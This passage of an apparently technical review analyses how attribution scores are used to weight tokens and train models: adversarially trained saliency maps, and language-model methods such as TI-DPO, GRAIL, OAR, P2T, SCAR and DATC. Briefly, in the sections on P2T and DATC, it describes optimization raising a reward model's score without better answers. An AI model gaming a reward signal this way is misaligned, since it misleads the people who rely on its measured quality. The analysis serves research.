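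Any method that trains on saliency maps also changes the model in ordinary ways, for example by regularizing it. Studies that leave the maps out of the loss help separate these changes from the effect of the maps themselves. Labelson, Tripathy and Koo (2021), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, trained networks with various regularization techniques on synthetic genomic data, where they could check the saliency maps against a known answer. Networks that generalized better did not necessarily have better maps, but there was no clear trade-off between the two. Well-tuned conventional regularization could achieve both about as well as more sophisticated techniques. Choosing a scoring model by its test accuracy may therefore result in poor saliency scores. Better maps after saliency training also don't prove that the saliency signal improved them, unless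 the control run was equally well regularized.

Adversarial training is a stronger intervention. It searches for the small change to each image that raises the loss most and trains on the changed image. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, give a simple reason why this should stabilize the maps. If a model has a single layer, f(x) = H(w · x), its gradient is H′(w · x)w, and for two inputs x and x′ the gradients differ by at most

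max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

Lower curvature and smaller weights therefore make the map less sensitive to small changes in the input.

The experiments support this only in part. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the Gini index of the gradient maps from 0.49 to 0.68. This index is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 as the total score concentrates in a few pixels. The maps also changed less when random noise was added to the images. But relative to the change in the logits, they became slightly less stable, with the measure rising from 2.33 to 2.55. This result is less worrying than it sounds, because the value can also rise when the logits barely change, which is what adversarial training aims for.

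Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring pixels and recording the effect on the model, since they had no planted answer to compare the maps with. Adversarial training hardly changed the score for input gradients, which went from 0.22 to 0.21 on clothing images and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and stayed at 0.13 on Imagenette. Integrated gradients improved on two of the three datasets.

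People's impressions changed much more. In a study with 65 participants, trust in the classification based on the map rose from 2.0 to 3.1 on a five-point agreement scale. Yet the model's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images had fallen from 90.9% to 80.5%. Sparse, tidy maps are evidently persuasive, and many papers on saliency training present them as evidence of success. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, one adversarially trained model's map mostly highlighted hairs, which were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

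### Amplified, corrected or not measured

The table sorts the results by what happened to errors in the maps, or to errors that the maps passed on as labels.

| Training signal | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Activation maps as labels, one network | Amplified | Errors grew throughout training, with extra unreliable labels added on purpose |
| Gradient masks, transformers | Possibly amplified | Precision against a planted answer fell slightly for five of six saliency methods |
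| Gradient masks, LSTM | Position artifact corrected | The bias toward late steps disappeared when only one block was informative |
| Gradient masks, convolutional networks on time series | Corrected in part | Precision against a planted answer rose |
| Activation maps as fixed labels, second network | Corrected, then memorized | Overlap with the truth on wrongly labelled pixels rose and then fell |
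| Dropping the highest-scoring features | Narrow maps corrected on VGG16 | Maps matched object outlines more often, which also favors broad maps |
| Guided backpropagation masks in Q-networks | Not measured | Rewards rose, but there was no random mask and no test of the maps' accuracy |
| Guided backpropagation as the target for gradients | Not measured | The scores that improved most also reward broader maps |
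| Gradient masks, text | Not measured | Deletion scores improved, but there was no planted answer |
| No saliency signal: regularization or adversarial training | Not measured | Maps changed, but no artifact could feed back through the loss |

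## How language-model methods compute token weights, and which faults they inherit

Language-model methods that train on attribution scores mostly use them as token weights. Designing such a method means choosing which model computes the scores, which output they explain, what each token is compared with, and how raw scores become weights. Most of the formulas and their faults are already known from image models. Most of the methods include a safeguard, but it does not always address the fault that matters most for the formula used.

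### A score without the preference

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, multiply the terms of the DPO margin by token weights. Their method, TI-DPO, reads a response up to its last token, takes the largest logit for that last position, and differentiates it with respect to the embedding eᵢ of each earlier token:

Iᵢ = Σₖ |∂(maxᵥ zᵥ)/∂eᵢₖ|

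Here zᵥ is the logit of token v, and k runs over the components of the embedding. Dividing each score by the sum over the response turns the scores into shares. The update treats these shares as constants, which amounts to a stop-gradient.

This formula doesn't include which response was preferred. The largest logit belongs to the token the model predicts is most likely to come last, often a full stop, so a high score means that a token contributed to that prediction. In advice to see a doctor, the word "promptly" may strongly affect which of two answers someone prefers but have little effect on the prediction of the final full stop. Yang and colleagues describe important tokens as those that affect the reward, but they score the preferred and rejected responses separately and never compare them.

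Srinivas and Fleuret's logit-shift result applies here because the target is a logit. Two models with identical probabilities have the same DPO loss on every pair of responses, but they can produce different token weights.

Taking absolute values means that noise increases a token's weight here too. If a token has no influence but each of the 3,000 components of its gradient contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, its score averages about 2.4 instead of 0.

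Yang and colleagues prove that their weights reduce the variance of the estimated reward difference. The proof assumes that unimportant tokens contribute only noise and have weights below 1. But uniform weights of 1/T for a response of T tokens and random weights that sum to 1 are also below 1, so the result doesn't depend on whether the gradients identify the important tokens. Small weights shrink the signal as well as the noise. If the weights of a 200-token response sum to 1, its contribution to the margin is about 200 times smaller than in ordinary DPO. A margin of 2 becomes 0.01, and the factor by which DPO scales the pair's gradient rises from 0.12 to almost 0.5. DPO therefore largely stops reducing the influence of pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

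### A score that fades as the answer becomes certain

Pala, Toh and Poria (2026), in *GRAIL*, choose a more relevant output. They train models on mathematics problems with a variant of GRPO and use the model's loss on its own final answer, L_ans, which is the negative log-probability of the answer tokens. The score of token t is

sₜ = ‖∂L_ans/∂eₜ ⊙ eₜ‖₂

This is gradient × input, except that it takes the length of the resulting vector instead of the sum of its components. If the components are 3 and −3, their sum is 0, which correctly estimates that setting the embedding to zero would have no first-order effect, but the vector's length is about 4.2. The length also has no sign, so a token that made the answer more likely and one that made it less likely can get the same score.

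GRAIL avoids the logit shift because it uses a log-probability, but it therefore meets saturation. For an answer that consists of one token a with probability p,

∂L_ans/∂eₜ = −(1 − p) · (∂z_a/∂eₜ − Σ qᵥ ∂zᵥ/∂eₜ)

where the sum runs over all other tokens v, and qᵥ is token v's share of the remaining probability. Every gradient in the response contains the same factor 1 − p. If the rest of the expression stays the same, all scores shrink by a factor of 100 when the model's confidence rises from 90% to 99.9%.

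The next steps undo this. Write the score as sₜ = (1 − p)cₜ. Its logarithm is log(1 − p) + log cₜ, and the first term is the same for every token. GRAIL subtracts the mean μ of the logarithms, which removes that term, and divides by their standard deviation σ:

wₜ = 1 + 0.5 · (log sₜ − μ)/σ, clipped to the range from 0.5 to 5

The logarithm also reduces the effect of outliers. Pala and colleagues found that a few tokens score several orders of magnitude higher than the rest. If one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of ten, a token with a hundred times the typical score gets a weight of 2, and an artifact that triples a token's score raises its weight by only 0.24.

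Standardization gives scores that are mostly noise the same spread as informative ones. The logarithm also includes a small constant ε to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If the scores are far below ε, log(sₜ + ε) is almost linear in sₜ, so the logarithm no longer compresses outliers.

When an answer has several tokens, each contributes its own factor of 1 − p, so there is no common factor to remove. If the tokens of a three-token answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.999 and 0.999, the first counts 500 times as much as either of the others, other things being equal. The weights therefore mostly reflect what influenced the least certain answer token.

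The logarithm also affects feedback, because GRAIL scores tokens with the model being trained. If the feedback loop from the two-feature model exists here at all, it amplifies an artifact only where the weight rises by a larger percentage than the score. Near a weight of 1, a 1% increase in the score raises GRAIL's weight by about 0.5/σ percent, which is more than 1% only when σ is below 0.5. With the wide spread that Pala and colleagues describe, σ is well above 0.5 and the loop would weaken the artifact. The loop could strengthen an artifact in a response whose tokens all score within a narrow range.

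### Weights set by hand

GRAIL overrides the formula for three kinds of tokens. The tokens of the final answer get the maximum weight of 5. The markers around the answer get a neutral weight of 1, because their closeness to the answer inflates their scores. All tokens after the answer, including the one that ends the response, also get a weight of 1.

Pala and colleagues say that answer tokens score low because their gradient is mostly self-referential. More precisely, an answer token can affect the loss only through the answer tokens after it. A single-token answer therefore scores exactly zero, even though no token in the response matters more for correctness. Every saliency method that scores inputs has this problem, because it measures a token's effect as an input and not its importance as a target.

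An ordinary token would have to be eight standard deviations above the mean to reach a weight of 5, so in practice the largest weights in GRAIL come from a rule about answers, not gradients. Comparing GRAIL with uniform weights measures the combined effect of the rule and the gradients.

Text after the answer can distort the weights of the reasoning tokens. It can't influence an answer that the model has already written, so its gradient is zero and its log-score is log ε. According to the paper, μ and σ cover all tokens of the response, which would include these. Suppose 100 reasoning tokens have log-scores with a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 1, five tokens follow the answer, and ε is 10⁻⁸. The five tokens have log-scores of −18.4 and raise σ from 1 to 3. A typical reasoning token now gets a weight of 1.11 instead of 1, and the weights of the reasoning tokens spread only a third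 as widely. With 20 tokens after the answer, the typical weight is 1.22. Leaving the late tokens out of μ and σ would fix this, but resetting their weights to 1 afterwards doesn't.

For the two Qwen3 models, the headline results come from a version that applies the weights only to wrong responses, as matching figures in the paper's tables show. The weights then depend on the outcome by design. Suppose "so" and "thus" each lead to success half the time, with advantages of +1 and −1, and have weights of 0.8 and 1.4. If the weights apply to all responses, both words have a weighted average of zero, and training leaves them alone. If they apply only to wrong responses, the averages are

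½ · 1 − ½ · 0.8 = 0.1 and ½ · 1 − ½ · 1.4 = −0.2

and training shifts probability from "thus" to "so". Whatever inflates a token's score, real influence or artifact, makes the model write it less.

### High weights at both ends of a response

Pala and colleagues also measured how GRAIL's weights vary with position. They rescaled the reasoning part of each response to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the weights at each point. The curve is U-shaped, with peaks in the first and last tenth. Between 0.2 and 0.8, the average for correct responses is about 1 or slightly less, while wrong responses have higher weights throughout.

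They attribute the peaks to the model's architecture. Every later token can draw on the opening tokens, and the closing tokens come directly before the answer, so tokens in both places accumulate gradient "regardless of their semantic content". This is an artifact by the definition used here, and GRAIL corrects only a small part of it. GRAIL gives the marker that opens the answer a neutral weight because it is close to the answer, but the reasoning tokens just before the marker are almost as close and keep their high weights.

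Some of the U shape may be real, since a solution often begins by setting up the problem and ends by stating the result. An average over positions can't separate the real part from the artifact. Separating them would require comparing the weights with the measured effect of changing tokens at each position.

Pala and colleagues suggest that the higher weights in the middle of wrong responses mark where the reasoning failed. The zero scores after the answer could also explain these higher weights. If wrong responses contain more text after the answer, their reasoning tokens get higher weights throughout, even if the gradients locate no errors.

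As shown earlier, a pure position artifact does limited damage in reinforcement learning. This holds even if the weights apply only to wrong responses, as long as every token that could appear at a position gets the same weight.

TI-DPO contains a correction for such a bias. Citing evidence that language models pay too little attention to the middle of long texts, Yang and colleagues mix the gradient shares with a bell curve over positions:

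P(t) = exp(−½((t − μ)/σ)²), W = λ · I + (1 − λ) · P

The curve's center μ is the middle of the response, its width σ is a quarter of the response's length, and λ is 0.7. At each end of the response, the curve is 14% as high as it is in the middle.

As printed, the formula doesn't divide the curve by its sum. For a 100-token response, the curve's values add up to about 60 and the gradient shares add up to 1, so the gradients would supply only about 4% of the total weight. Since the paper calls W a mixture of two distributions, both parts are probably meant to sum to 1.

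In that case, the correction gives equally important tokens equal weights only if their gradient shares are 1.9 times as high at the ends as in the middle. If the gradients have no such bias, the correction creates a position bias of its own by giving a middle token 1.6 times the weight of an end token. TI-DPO sets the strength of the curve by a rule of thumb about its width, not from a measured bias in the scores. GRAIL has a measured position bias but does not correct for it.

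### Padding and noise

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* describes two ways to score tokens by their effect on the model's answer distribution. Its method, OAR, exists in a version that replaces tokens and a cheaper one that uses gradients. The first replaces token t with padding and computes the KL divergence between the answer distributions before and after:

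Iₜ = KL(P ‖ P₍ₜ₎)

This score measures an actual change, so gradient saturation does not affect it, and it uses probabilities, so the logit shift does not affect it either. By Pinsker's inequality, replacing the token can change the probability of any set of answers, including the set a checker would accept, by at most √(Iₜ/2). A score of 0.0002 limits the change to 1 percentage point, and a score of 0.02 limits it to 10.

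The guarantee works in only one direction, because a token can also score high when replacing it moves probability from one wrong answer to another and leaves the chance of a correct answer unchanged. It also covers only replacements that leave the rest of the response unchanged. Suppose a model computes 6 · 7 in the middle of a solution and later writes "so the answer is 42". If the "7" is replaced, the model can still copy 42 from the later sentence, so the "7" scores close to zero even though the whole solution depended on it. GRAIL's gradients have the same limitation, since they also hold the later tokens fixed. This limitation favours tokens near the end and may explain part of GRAIL's U.

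Token scores also depend on how the answer distribution is defined. For answers of several tokens, OAR averages the logits over the positions that predict the answer and then applies a softmax. Changes at different positions can cancel in this average. If the logit gap between two digits falls by 3 at one position and rises by 3 at another, the average is unchanged and the token gets a score of zero. Early in training, when the model may not yet mark its answers reliably, OAR instead uses the logits at the last position of the response.

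Replacing every token in turn made training take 4.2 times as long per token as GRPO, even with many replacements processed together. The gradient version took 1.4 times as long.

The gradient version can't simply differentiate the divergence between the answer distribution and itself. That divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero as well. OAR therefore adds random noise to all the embeddings, computes the noisy answer distribution P̃, and differentiates J = KL(P ‖ P̃). The score is |gₜ · eₜ|, where gₜ is the gradient of J with respect to eₜ. If the clean distribution P is held constant, as its role as "teacher" suggests, the gradient is

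gₜ = Σᵥ (p̃ᵥ − pᵥ) · ∂zᵥ/∂eₜ

Without noise, every bracket is zero. With a little noise, each bracket is approximately a linear function of the noise:

p̃ᵥ − pᵥ ≈ Σₛ (∂pᵥ/∂eₛ) · εₛ

where εₛ is the noise added to token s. The brackets are as likely to be positive as negative, and to first order they average zero over many draws. A single draw therefore gives a gradient that is random to first order, and so is the score.

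How much this matters depends on the number of plausible answers. With only two, the brackets are δ and −δ, and the gradient is δ · ∂(z₁ − z₂)/∂eₜ. The random number δ is the same for every token, so it scales all the scores equally and doesn't change their ranking. The result is ordinary gradient × input for the difference between two logits, which is a reasonable score.

With three plausible answers, the ranking of tokens itself becomes random. Suppose one token affects only answer B's logit and another affects only answer C's, equally strongly. If the noise raises B's probability by 0.02 and C's by 0.001, the first token scores 20 times as high as the second. Another draw of the noise can reverse their order. GRAIL's gradient has the same form, but the answer the model wrote fixes the bracketed terms, so the same response always gets the same scores.

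Fresh noise at each training step averages out only partly, because the score takes an absolute value. Averaging the scores over several draws would help, but averaging the gradients before taking the absolute value would also remove the first-order signal.

Both versions of OAR then convert scores into weights in the same way. They take log(1 + Iₜ), rescale the results so that the lowest in the response is 0 and the highest 1, and pass them through a gate. With Î for the rescaled score and τ for a threshold, the weight before normalization is

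Î/τ below the threshold, and 1 + β(Î − τ)/(1 − τ) above it

In the main experiments, β is 2 and the threshold is set so that 60% of tokens are above it. Finally, all weights are scaled to average 1.

The gate limits outliers well. Scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 1 give final weights of about 0, 0.55, 0.88, 0.96 and 2.6, whereas weights proportional to the scores would give the last token 93% of the total. But the lowest-scoring token always gets a weight of zero, even if all the tokens matter almost equally. And unlike GRAIL's logarithm, log(1 + Iₜ) hardly compresses scores below 1, so only the gate limits outliers among small scores.

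### Tokens that sway a reward model

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, take their scores from a frozen process reward model, which rates each step of a solution. Their method, P2T, defines a token's influence as the change in the step's reward R when a null token replaces it. To avoid one forward pass per token, it uses a first-order estimate:

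Iᵢ ≈ ∇R · (eᵢ − e₀)

where the gradient is taken with respect to eᵢ, and e₀ is the embedding of the null token. This is gradient × input with an explicit reference point, and it is just as vulnerable to saturation.

The choice of null token can change the ranking. Suppose two tokens have one-component embeddings of 4 and 2 and gradients of 1 and 3. A null embedding of 0 gives them scores of 4 and 6, while one of 1.5 gives 2.5 and 1.5, which reverses their order. Wu and colleagues use the padding token because it almost never occurs inside a solution but is a real token that appeared in the model's training. They argue that the end-of-turn token would be a poor choice because it signals a completed response, which is what the reward model evaluates. GRAIL and the gradient version of OAR multiply the gradient by the embedding itself, which implicitly makes the null embedding a vector of zeros,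 an input that never occurs.

P2T's safeguard is the simplest and probably the strongest of any method here. If R is the reward of a step, each of its tokens receives

Rᵢ = R + η · wᵢ · R, with wᵢ = |Iᵢ| / Σⱼ |Iⱼ| and η = 0.5

Wu and colleagues keep the first term because gradient estimates can be noisy. When the step reward is positive, this term sets a minimum for each token's reward, and errors in the scores can raise that reward by at most half. In a step of 50 tokens, the average token gets only 1% more than the step reward. The scores also divide credit only within a step, so a position bias across the whole response can't move credit from the middle steps to the ends, although a smaller bias within each step may remain.

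The weights ignore the sign of the influence, so a token that lowers the reward model's rating can receive the largest bonus in a step with a positive reward, and a token that raises the rating can receive the heaviest penalty in a step with a negative reward. A signed version did worse in training, perhaps because positive and negative influences don't balance within a step.

P2T adds the token rewards to the GRPO advantage without subtracting an average. If most step rewards are positive, the policy-gradient bias described earlier consistently pushes the model to write tokens that the reward model is sensitive to, whether or not they improve the solution. The small size of the bonus limits this effect too.

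### Shares of the reward that add up

Two methods from 2025 divide a frozen reward model's score among the tokens of a response by testing many combinations of tokens. The Shapley value, as in the cost-sharing example, averages a token's contribution over every order in which the tokens can be added. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* with the sentence "I like apples", which has a reward of 2.1. The three words get 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17, which add up to 2.1 apart from rounding. Removing one word at a time would instead give 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, which add up to 2.4.

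*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards each token with its Shapley value, or each phrase or sentence if the response is long. To calculate these values, it replaces the parts it leaves out with blank spaces, which assumes that a reward model can sensibly judge text with gaps. The rewards can be negative, unlike the absolute values used in other methods.

Computing Shapley values exactly for N parts needs 2ᴺ versions of the text, so both methods use Owen values, which treat groups of parts as blocks. Koo and colleagues state that Owen values provably equal Shapley values, but in general Owen values depend on the grouping. Suppose the reward is 1 when at least two of three tokens are present and 0 otherwise. Each token has a Shapley value of ⅓. If the first two tokens form a group, their Owen values are ½ each and the third token's is 0.

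Koo and colleagues also use LIME, which fits a linear model to the rewards of many masked versions of a text and takes its coefficients as scores. They pass the scores through a softmax function, so even a token with a negative score gets a share of a positive reward. They then mix the results with the original reward at the end of the response. An automatic search tries different mixing weights in 25 short training runs, each on 80 examples, and picks those with the highest average reward on validation data. This guards against noisy scores, but it selects weights that raise the reward, whether or not the scores are faithful. Since each run starts from the best model so far, later settings have an advantage over earlier ones. In their examples, almost all the mixtures still favour the last token, probably because the reward model produces its score there.

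Both papers contain a theorem that such rewards leave the best policy unchanged. In one version, which is easy to prove, the shares of every complete response add up to its original reward, so the total reward and the policy that maximizes it stay the same. This is equally true of uniform or random shares, so it is not evidence that the scores are right.

It also doesn't carry over to the training algorithm. Both papers use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which evaluates each token by the rewards from that token onward. Ignoring earlier rewards is safe if they are already fixed, but here an early token's share of the reward depends on later tokens. Koo and colleagues' proof relies on a classic result about rewards that depend only on the text so far, and scores computed from the finished response don't meet that condition.

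A response of two tokens shows the consequence. The first token is A and the second is B or C. The complete response AB has a reward of 1 and AC has a reward of 0.8. Alone, C is worth 0.8, while A and B are worth nothing. The Shapley values are

- 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B in the response AB
- 0 for A and 0.8 for C in the response AC

At the second token, B gets a credit of 0.5 and C gets 0.8, so a model trained with PPO learns to write C, although AB is the better response. B gets less because it shares the credit for AB with A, which is already written. Applying the softmax function first leads to the same choice, with 0.5 for B and 0.55 for C. Cao and colleagues' method can also give part of the reward at the end of the response, and in this example the model learns to write B if that part is more than 60%.

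### Attention as a weight

Attention weights describe how strongly each position in a transformer draws on every other position. They require little extra compute because the model already calculates them, but they don't measure a derivative or the effect of changing the input. By the last layer, each position also holds information from earlier tokens, so attention to a full stop may reflect information from the sentence before it.

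Cao and colleagues compare SCAR with attention-based credit, an earlier method that divides the reward according to the attention in the reward model's last layer. In their example, a film review that ends in "powerful and moving story", the attention-based method gives much of the credit to the final full stop. SCAR gives "moving" 4.0 and the full stop 0.8. Attention weights also can't be negative, so an unfavourable phrase can't lose credit.

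*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) brings the preference back into the weight calculation. Its method, AttentionPO, shows a frozen copy of the model both responses and asks which is better. Each token's weight is the attention from the one-token verdict to that token, averaged over both orders of presentation. The weights sum to 1 within each response, and AttentionPO then multiplies them by the response's length to keep the DPO margin at its usual scale. TI-DPO's formula doesn't preserve that scale.

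The known artifact here is the attention sink, the tendency of language models to attend heavily to the first token whatever it is. In one of the two models, the first token received 12.55% of the attention, the second 3.35% and the third 2.55%. Huang and colleagues reset the first token to the average weight and spread the excess over the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights. This leaves the second and third tokens well above average. In a response of 269 tokens, the average length of that model's preferred responses, the second token would still have about 3.8% of the weight, about ten times the average of 0.37%.

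Seven of the ten tokens with the highest average weights for that model are words of judgment, such as "True" and "No". These words may be important, or the verdict token may simply attend to words that resemble a verdict. Response length probably also contributes. Each response's weights sum to 1, so a word that often makes up most of a short answer automatically has a high average weight.

### The choices side by side

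| Method | Scorer | Output explained | Reference point | Normalization | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-DPO | Model in training | Largest logit at the last position | None | Shares that sum to 1 | Bell curve over positions |
| GRAIL | Model in training | Loss on the model's own answer | Zero embedding, implicitly | Logarithm, then fixed mean and spread | Clipping; hand-set weights for the answer, its markers and later text |
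| OAR, replacement | Model in training | Answer distribution | Padding token | Rescaled from 0 to 1, then averaging 1 | Gate that limits high scores |
| OAR, gradient | Model in training | Divergence caused by noise | Zero embedding, implicitly | Same as for replacement | Same gate |
| P2T | Frozen process reward model | Reward of a step | Padding token | Shares within each step | Full step reward for every token |
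| Shapley and LIME shaping | Frozen reward model | Reward of the response | Masked tokens | Softmax | Mixing weights chosen by validation reward |
| SCAR | Frozen reward model | Reward of the response | Blank spaces | Shares that sum to the reward | Optional part of the reward at the end |
| Attention-based credit | Frozen reward model | None; attention in the last layer | None | Shares of the reward | The total reward stays the same |
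| AttentionPO | Frozen copy of the starting model | None; attention from a verdict on both responses | None | Averaging 1 | First token reset; both orders of presentation |

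## Whether attribution weights beat uniform and random weights in language models

TI-DPO, OAR, GRAIL and P2T all outperform uniform weights in their developers' own tests. But each method also changes something else, such as the reward, the loss or the weight of the final answer, so part of the gain may come from that change. Comparisons with random weights, tests with deliberately worse scores and reruns by other groups help to show how much of the gain comes from the attribution scores.

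### How much of the headline gain comes from the weights

The size of P2T's gain depends on the baseline. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, and averaged its accuracy over seven benchmarks. It reached 48.0% with GRPO and 53.8% with P2T, but P2T also uses step ratings from a process reward model, which GRPO lacks. When every token received the rating of its step, accuracy was 50.6%, so dividing the ratings among tokens added 3.2 of the 5.8 points. The study's other models gained between 2.5 and 9.4 points on average, but without this intermediate run, those gains can't be split between the step ratings and their division among tokens.

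TI-DPO adds a second loss, which pulls newly generated responses toward the preferred response and away from the rejected one. In an ablation by Yang and colleagues, the full method averaged 60.7 across six task categories, and a version with uniform weights averaged 56.6. That version presumably kept the second loss, in which case TI-DPO's weights would account for the difference of about 4 points.

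GRAIL beat GRPO by an average of 3.6 points across five models. For the two Qwen3 models, that average uses the version that weights only wrong responses, the best of three that Pala and colleagues tried. Weighting all responses instead reduces the gain from 3.7 to 3.0 points on the 4-billion-parameter model and from 4.3 to 1.1 on the 8-billion-parameter one. Reporting the best of three variants favours GRAIL, because GRPO had no comparable variants to choose from.

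The largest gain comes from Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment (DATC), the method of Hu and colleagues. It estimates whether making a token more likely would raise the score of a frozen reward model:

dₜ = gₜ · kₜ, wₜ = T · softmax(A·dₜ/τ)

Here gₜ is the direction in which moving the model's logits would raise the reward, and kₜ is the direction that makes the written token more likely. A is the response's advantage, and τ is set so that weights stay between ¼ and 4. DATC scores each token as a target, which is the token's role in training, while most other methods score it as an input. DATC still relies on a first-order estimate from the reward model's input gradient.

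On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answers beat reference answers, DATC raised the win rate of Qwen3-14B-Base from 37.4% to 49.6%. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the win rate rose only from 72.8% to 73.7%, less than the standard deviation of 1.6 points across three DATC runs. The reward model's score rose more consistently. For Llama-3.1-8B-Base, it rose from 4.6 to 11.8, while the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 9.7% to 12.6%. Some of DATC's extra optimization evidently raises the reward model's score without improving the answers as measured by other tests.

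### Random and shuffled weights

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* compares OAR with random weights on three models. The table gives average scores on mathematics benchmarks. For the two larger models, the averages combine single-attempt accuracy with the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Weights | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
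|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (GRPO) | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
| Random | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Entropy | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| OAR, gradient | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| OAR, replacement | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

Random weights did no better than uniform ones on any model, so OAR's gain doesn't come from just making the weights uneven. In visual question answering, by contrast, using random regions reproduced the full gains of HINT and SCR.

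The random runs also give a rough measure of chance variation. Random weights that are independent of the gradient change only the scale of the average update, so these runs should end up close to GRPO. They differ from it by 0.2, 0.5 and 0 points. OAR's gains of 1.4 to 2.4 points on all three models are several times larger, so they are probably real, although three pairs of runs are a small sample.

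The random weights are a weak match for OAR's own weights. They are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so after rescaling to an average of 1, none can exceed 2. Their effective-token ratio is (½)²/(⅓) = 0.75, compared with 1 for uniform weights. In the earlier five-token example of OAR's gate, the ratio is 0.57 and the largest weight is 2.6. Random weights with a wider spread might do worse than GRPO, or they might have a regularization effect that these draws are too mild to cause.

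Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by shuffling DATC's weights within each response. The shuffled weights have exactly the same values as the real ones, but in the wrong places. On Qwen3-14B-Base, they lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 32.6%, compared with 37.4% for GRPO and 49.6% for DATC. By the formula for location share used earlier for image regions, location accounts for

(49.6 − 32.6) / (49.6 − 37.4) = 139%

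of the gain. As with VisFIS, the share exceeds 100% because the placebo did harm. The advantage over uniform weights, 12 points, is the more cautious estimate of what the weights are worth.

Shuffling shouldn't bias the update, so the harm probably comes from noisier training. Chance is a less likely explanation. DATC's runs have a standard deviation of 1.1 points on this test. If all runs vary that much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and the observed difference is three times that. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the shuffled weights lowered the score by only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

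Yang and colleagues include both uniform and random weights in their ablation on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Weights | General | Math | Reasoning | Code | Instructions | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.4 | 77.7 | 26.6 | 28.0 | 51.5 | 76.8 |
| Random | 63.7 | 77.8 | 28.0 | 28.5 | 55.0 | 78.0 |
| Uniform | 64.0 | 78.2 | 30.5 | 29.0 | 58.0 | 80.0 |
| Gradient only | 64.5 | 79.7 | 32.7 | 31.5 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
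| Gradient and position curve | 65.4 | 80.7 | 34.6 | 33.0 | 63.5 | 86.8 |

The order is the same in every category. Random weights may do worse here than in OAR's experiment because DPO puts them inside the logistic function, where noise doesn't average out. But Yang and colleagues don't describe how they drew the random weights, or whether each uniform weight is 1 or 1/T. These options give margins of very different sizes, so the comparison may partly reflect the scale of the weights.

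### Weights from position or entropy alone

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues vary the mix of gradient scores and position curve in TI-DPO's weights, from λ = 0 (only the curve) to λ = 1 (only the gradients). The curve is fixed and takes no account of what the response says. The curve alone scored 79.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 80.8 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Gradients alone scored 80.2 and 81.0, which is 0.4 and 0.2 points higher.

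Mixtures did better than either, with 81.0 and 81.9 at λ = 0.7. Both scores rise and fall smoothly as λ changes, which suggests that this advantage of about one point isn't just noise. The curve might correct a real position bias in the gradients, or it might dilute noisy gradients, which uniform weights could also do. No run tests this second explanation by mixing gradients with uniform weights.

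The appendix doesn't name the model, but the scores at λ = 0.7 closely match those of TI-DPO on Llama-3.2-3B, where ordinary DPO scored 79.0 on GSM8K and 78.0 on IFEval. If that is the model, the curve without the gradients, together with whatever the second loss contributes, would account for 0.8 of the 2-point gain on GSM8K and 2.8 of the 3.9-point gain on IFEval. This is hard to reconcile with the main ablation, in which removing the curve lowered the instruction score by 3.5 points. The scale of the curve is also uncertain. If the code follows the printed formula, the gradients have almost no influence even at λ = 0.7.

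Weights that followed a smooth curve did far better than the random row of the ablation would suggest. Random weights are therefore an easy baseline to beat, and much of the success of a method that beats them may still come from position.

Entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, is another alternative that needs no attribution. In OAR's experiments, the entropy method achieved between a third and four fifths of the gradient version's gain over GRPO. However, the two methods differ in how they apply their scores as well as in the scores themselves. The entropy method adds a bonus to the advantage and never subtracts from it, whereas OAR multiplies the advantage by weights that average 1. Running entropy through OAR's gate would show which of the two differences matters.

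KTAE, which adjusts each token's advantage by how strongly the token is associated with correct answers, came even closer to OAR. It averaged 59.0 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 59.2 and 59.5 for the two versions of OAR. Some of KTAE's figures come from its original paper rather than a rerun. Attribution is one of several ways to improve on uniform weights, and its lead over the others is small.

Part of DATC's benefit may also come from the model's uncertainty about each token. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the written one has probability p. Then dₜ is proportional to p(1 − p)², which is 0.125 at p = 0.5 but about 0.0001 at p = 0.99. A token the model was nearly certain of therefore gets a score near zero, regardless of the reward model. Shuffling the scores removes both this link to uncertainty and the information from the reward model, so the shuffled run can't separate their effects.

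### Whether better scores train better models

If attribution scores are responsible for the gains, better scores should train better models. OAR's developers checked score quality on 500 responses from Qwen2.5-7B. They took correct responses, replaced one token at a time with the model's second choice, and let the model rewrite the rest. If the final answer became wrong, they counted the token as critical. At every cutoff, the top-scoring tokens of both OAR versions included more critical tokens than the most uncertain tokens did. The replacement version did best.

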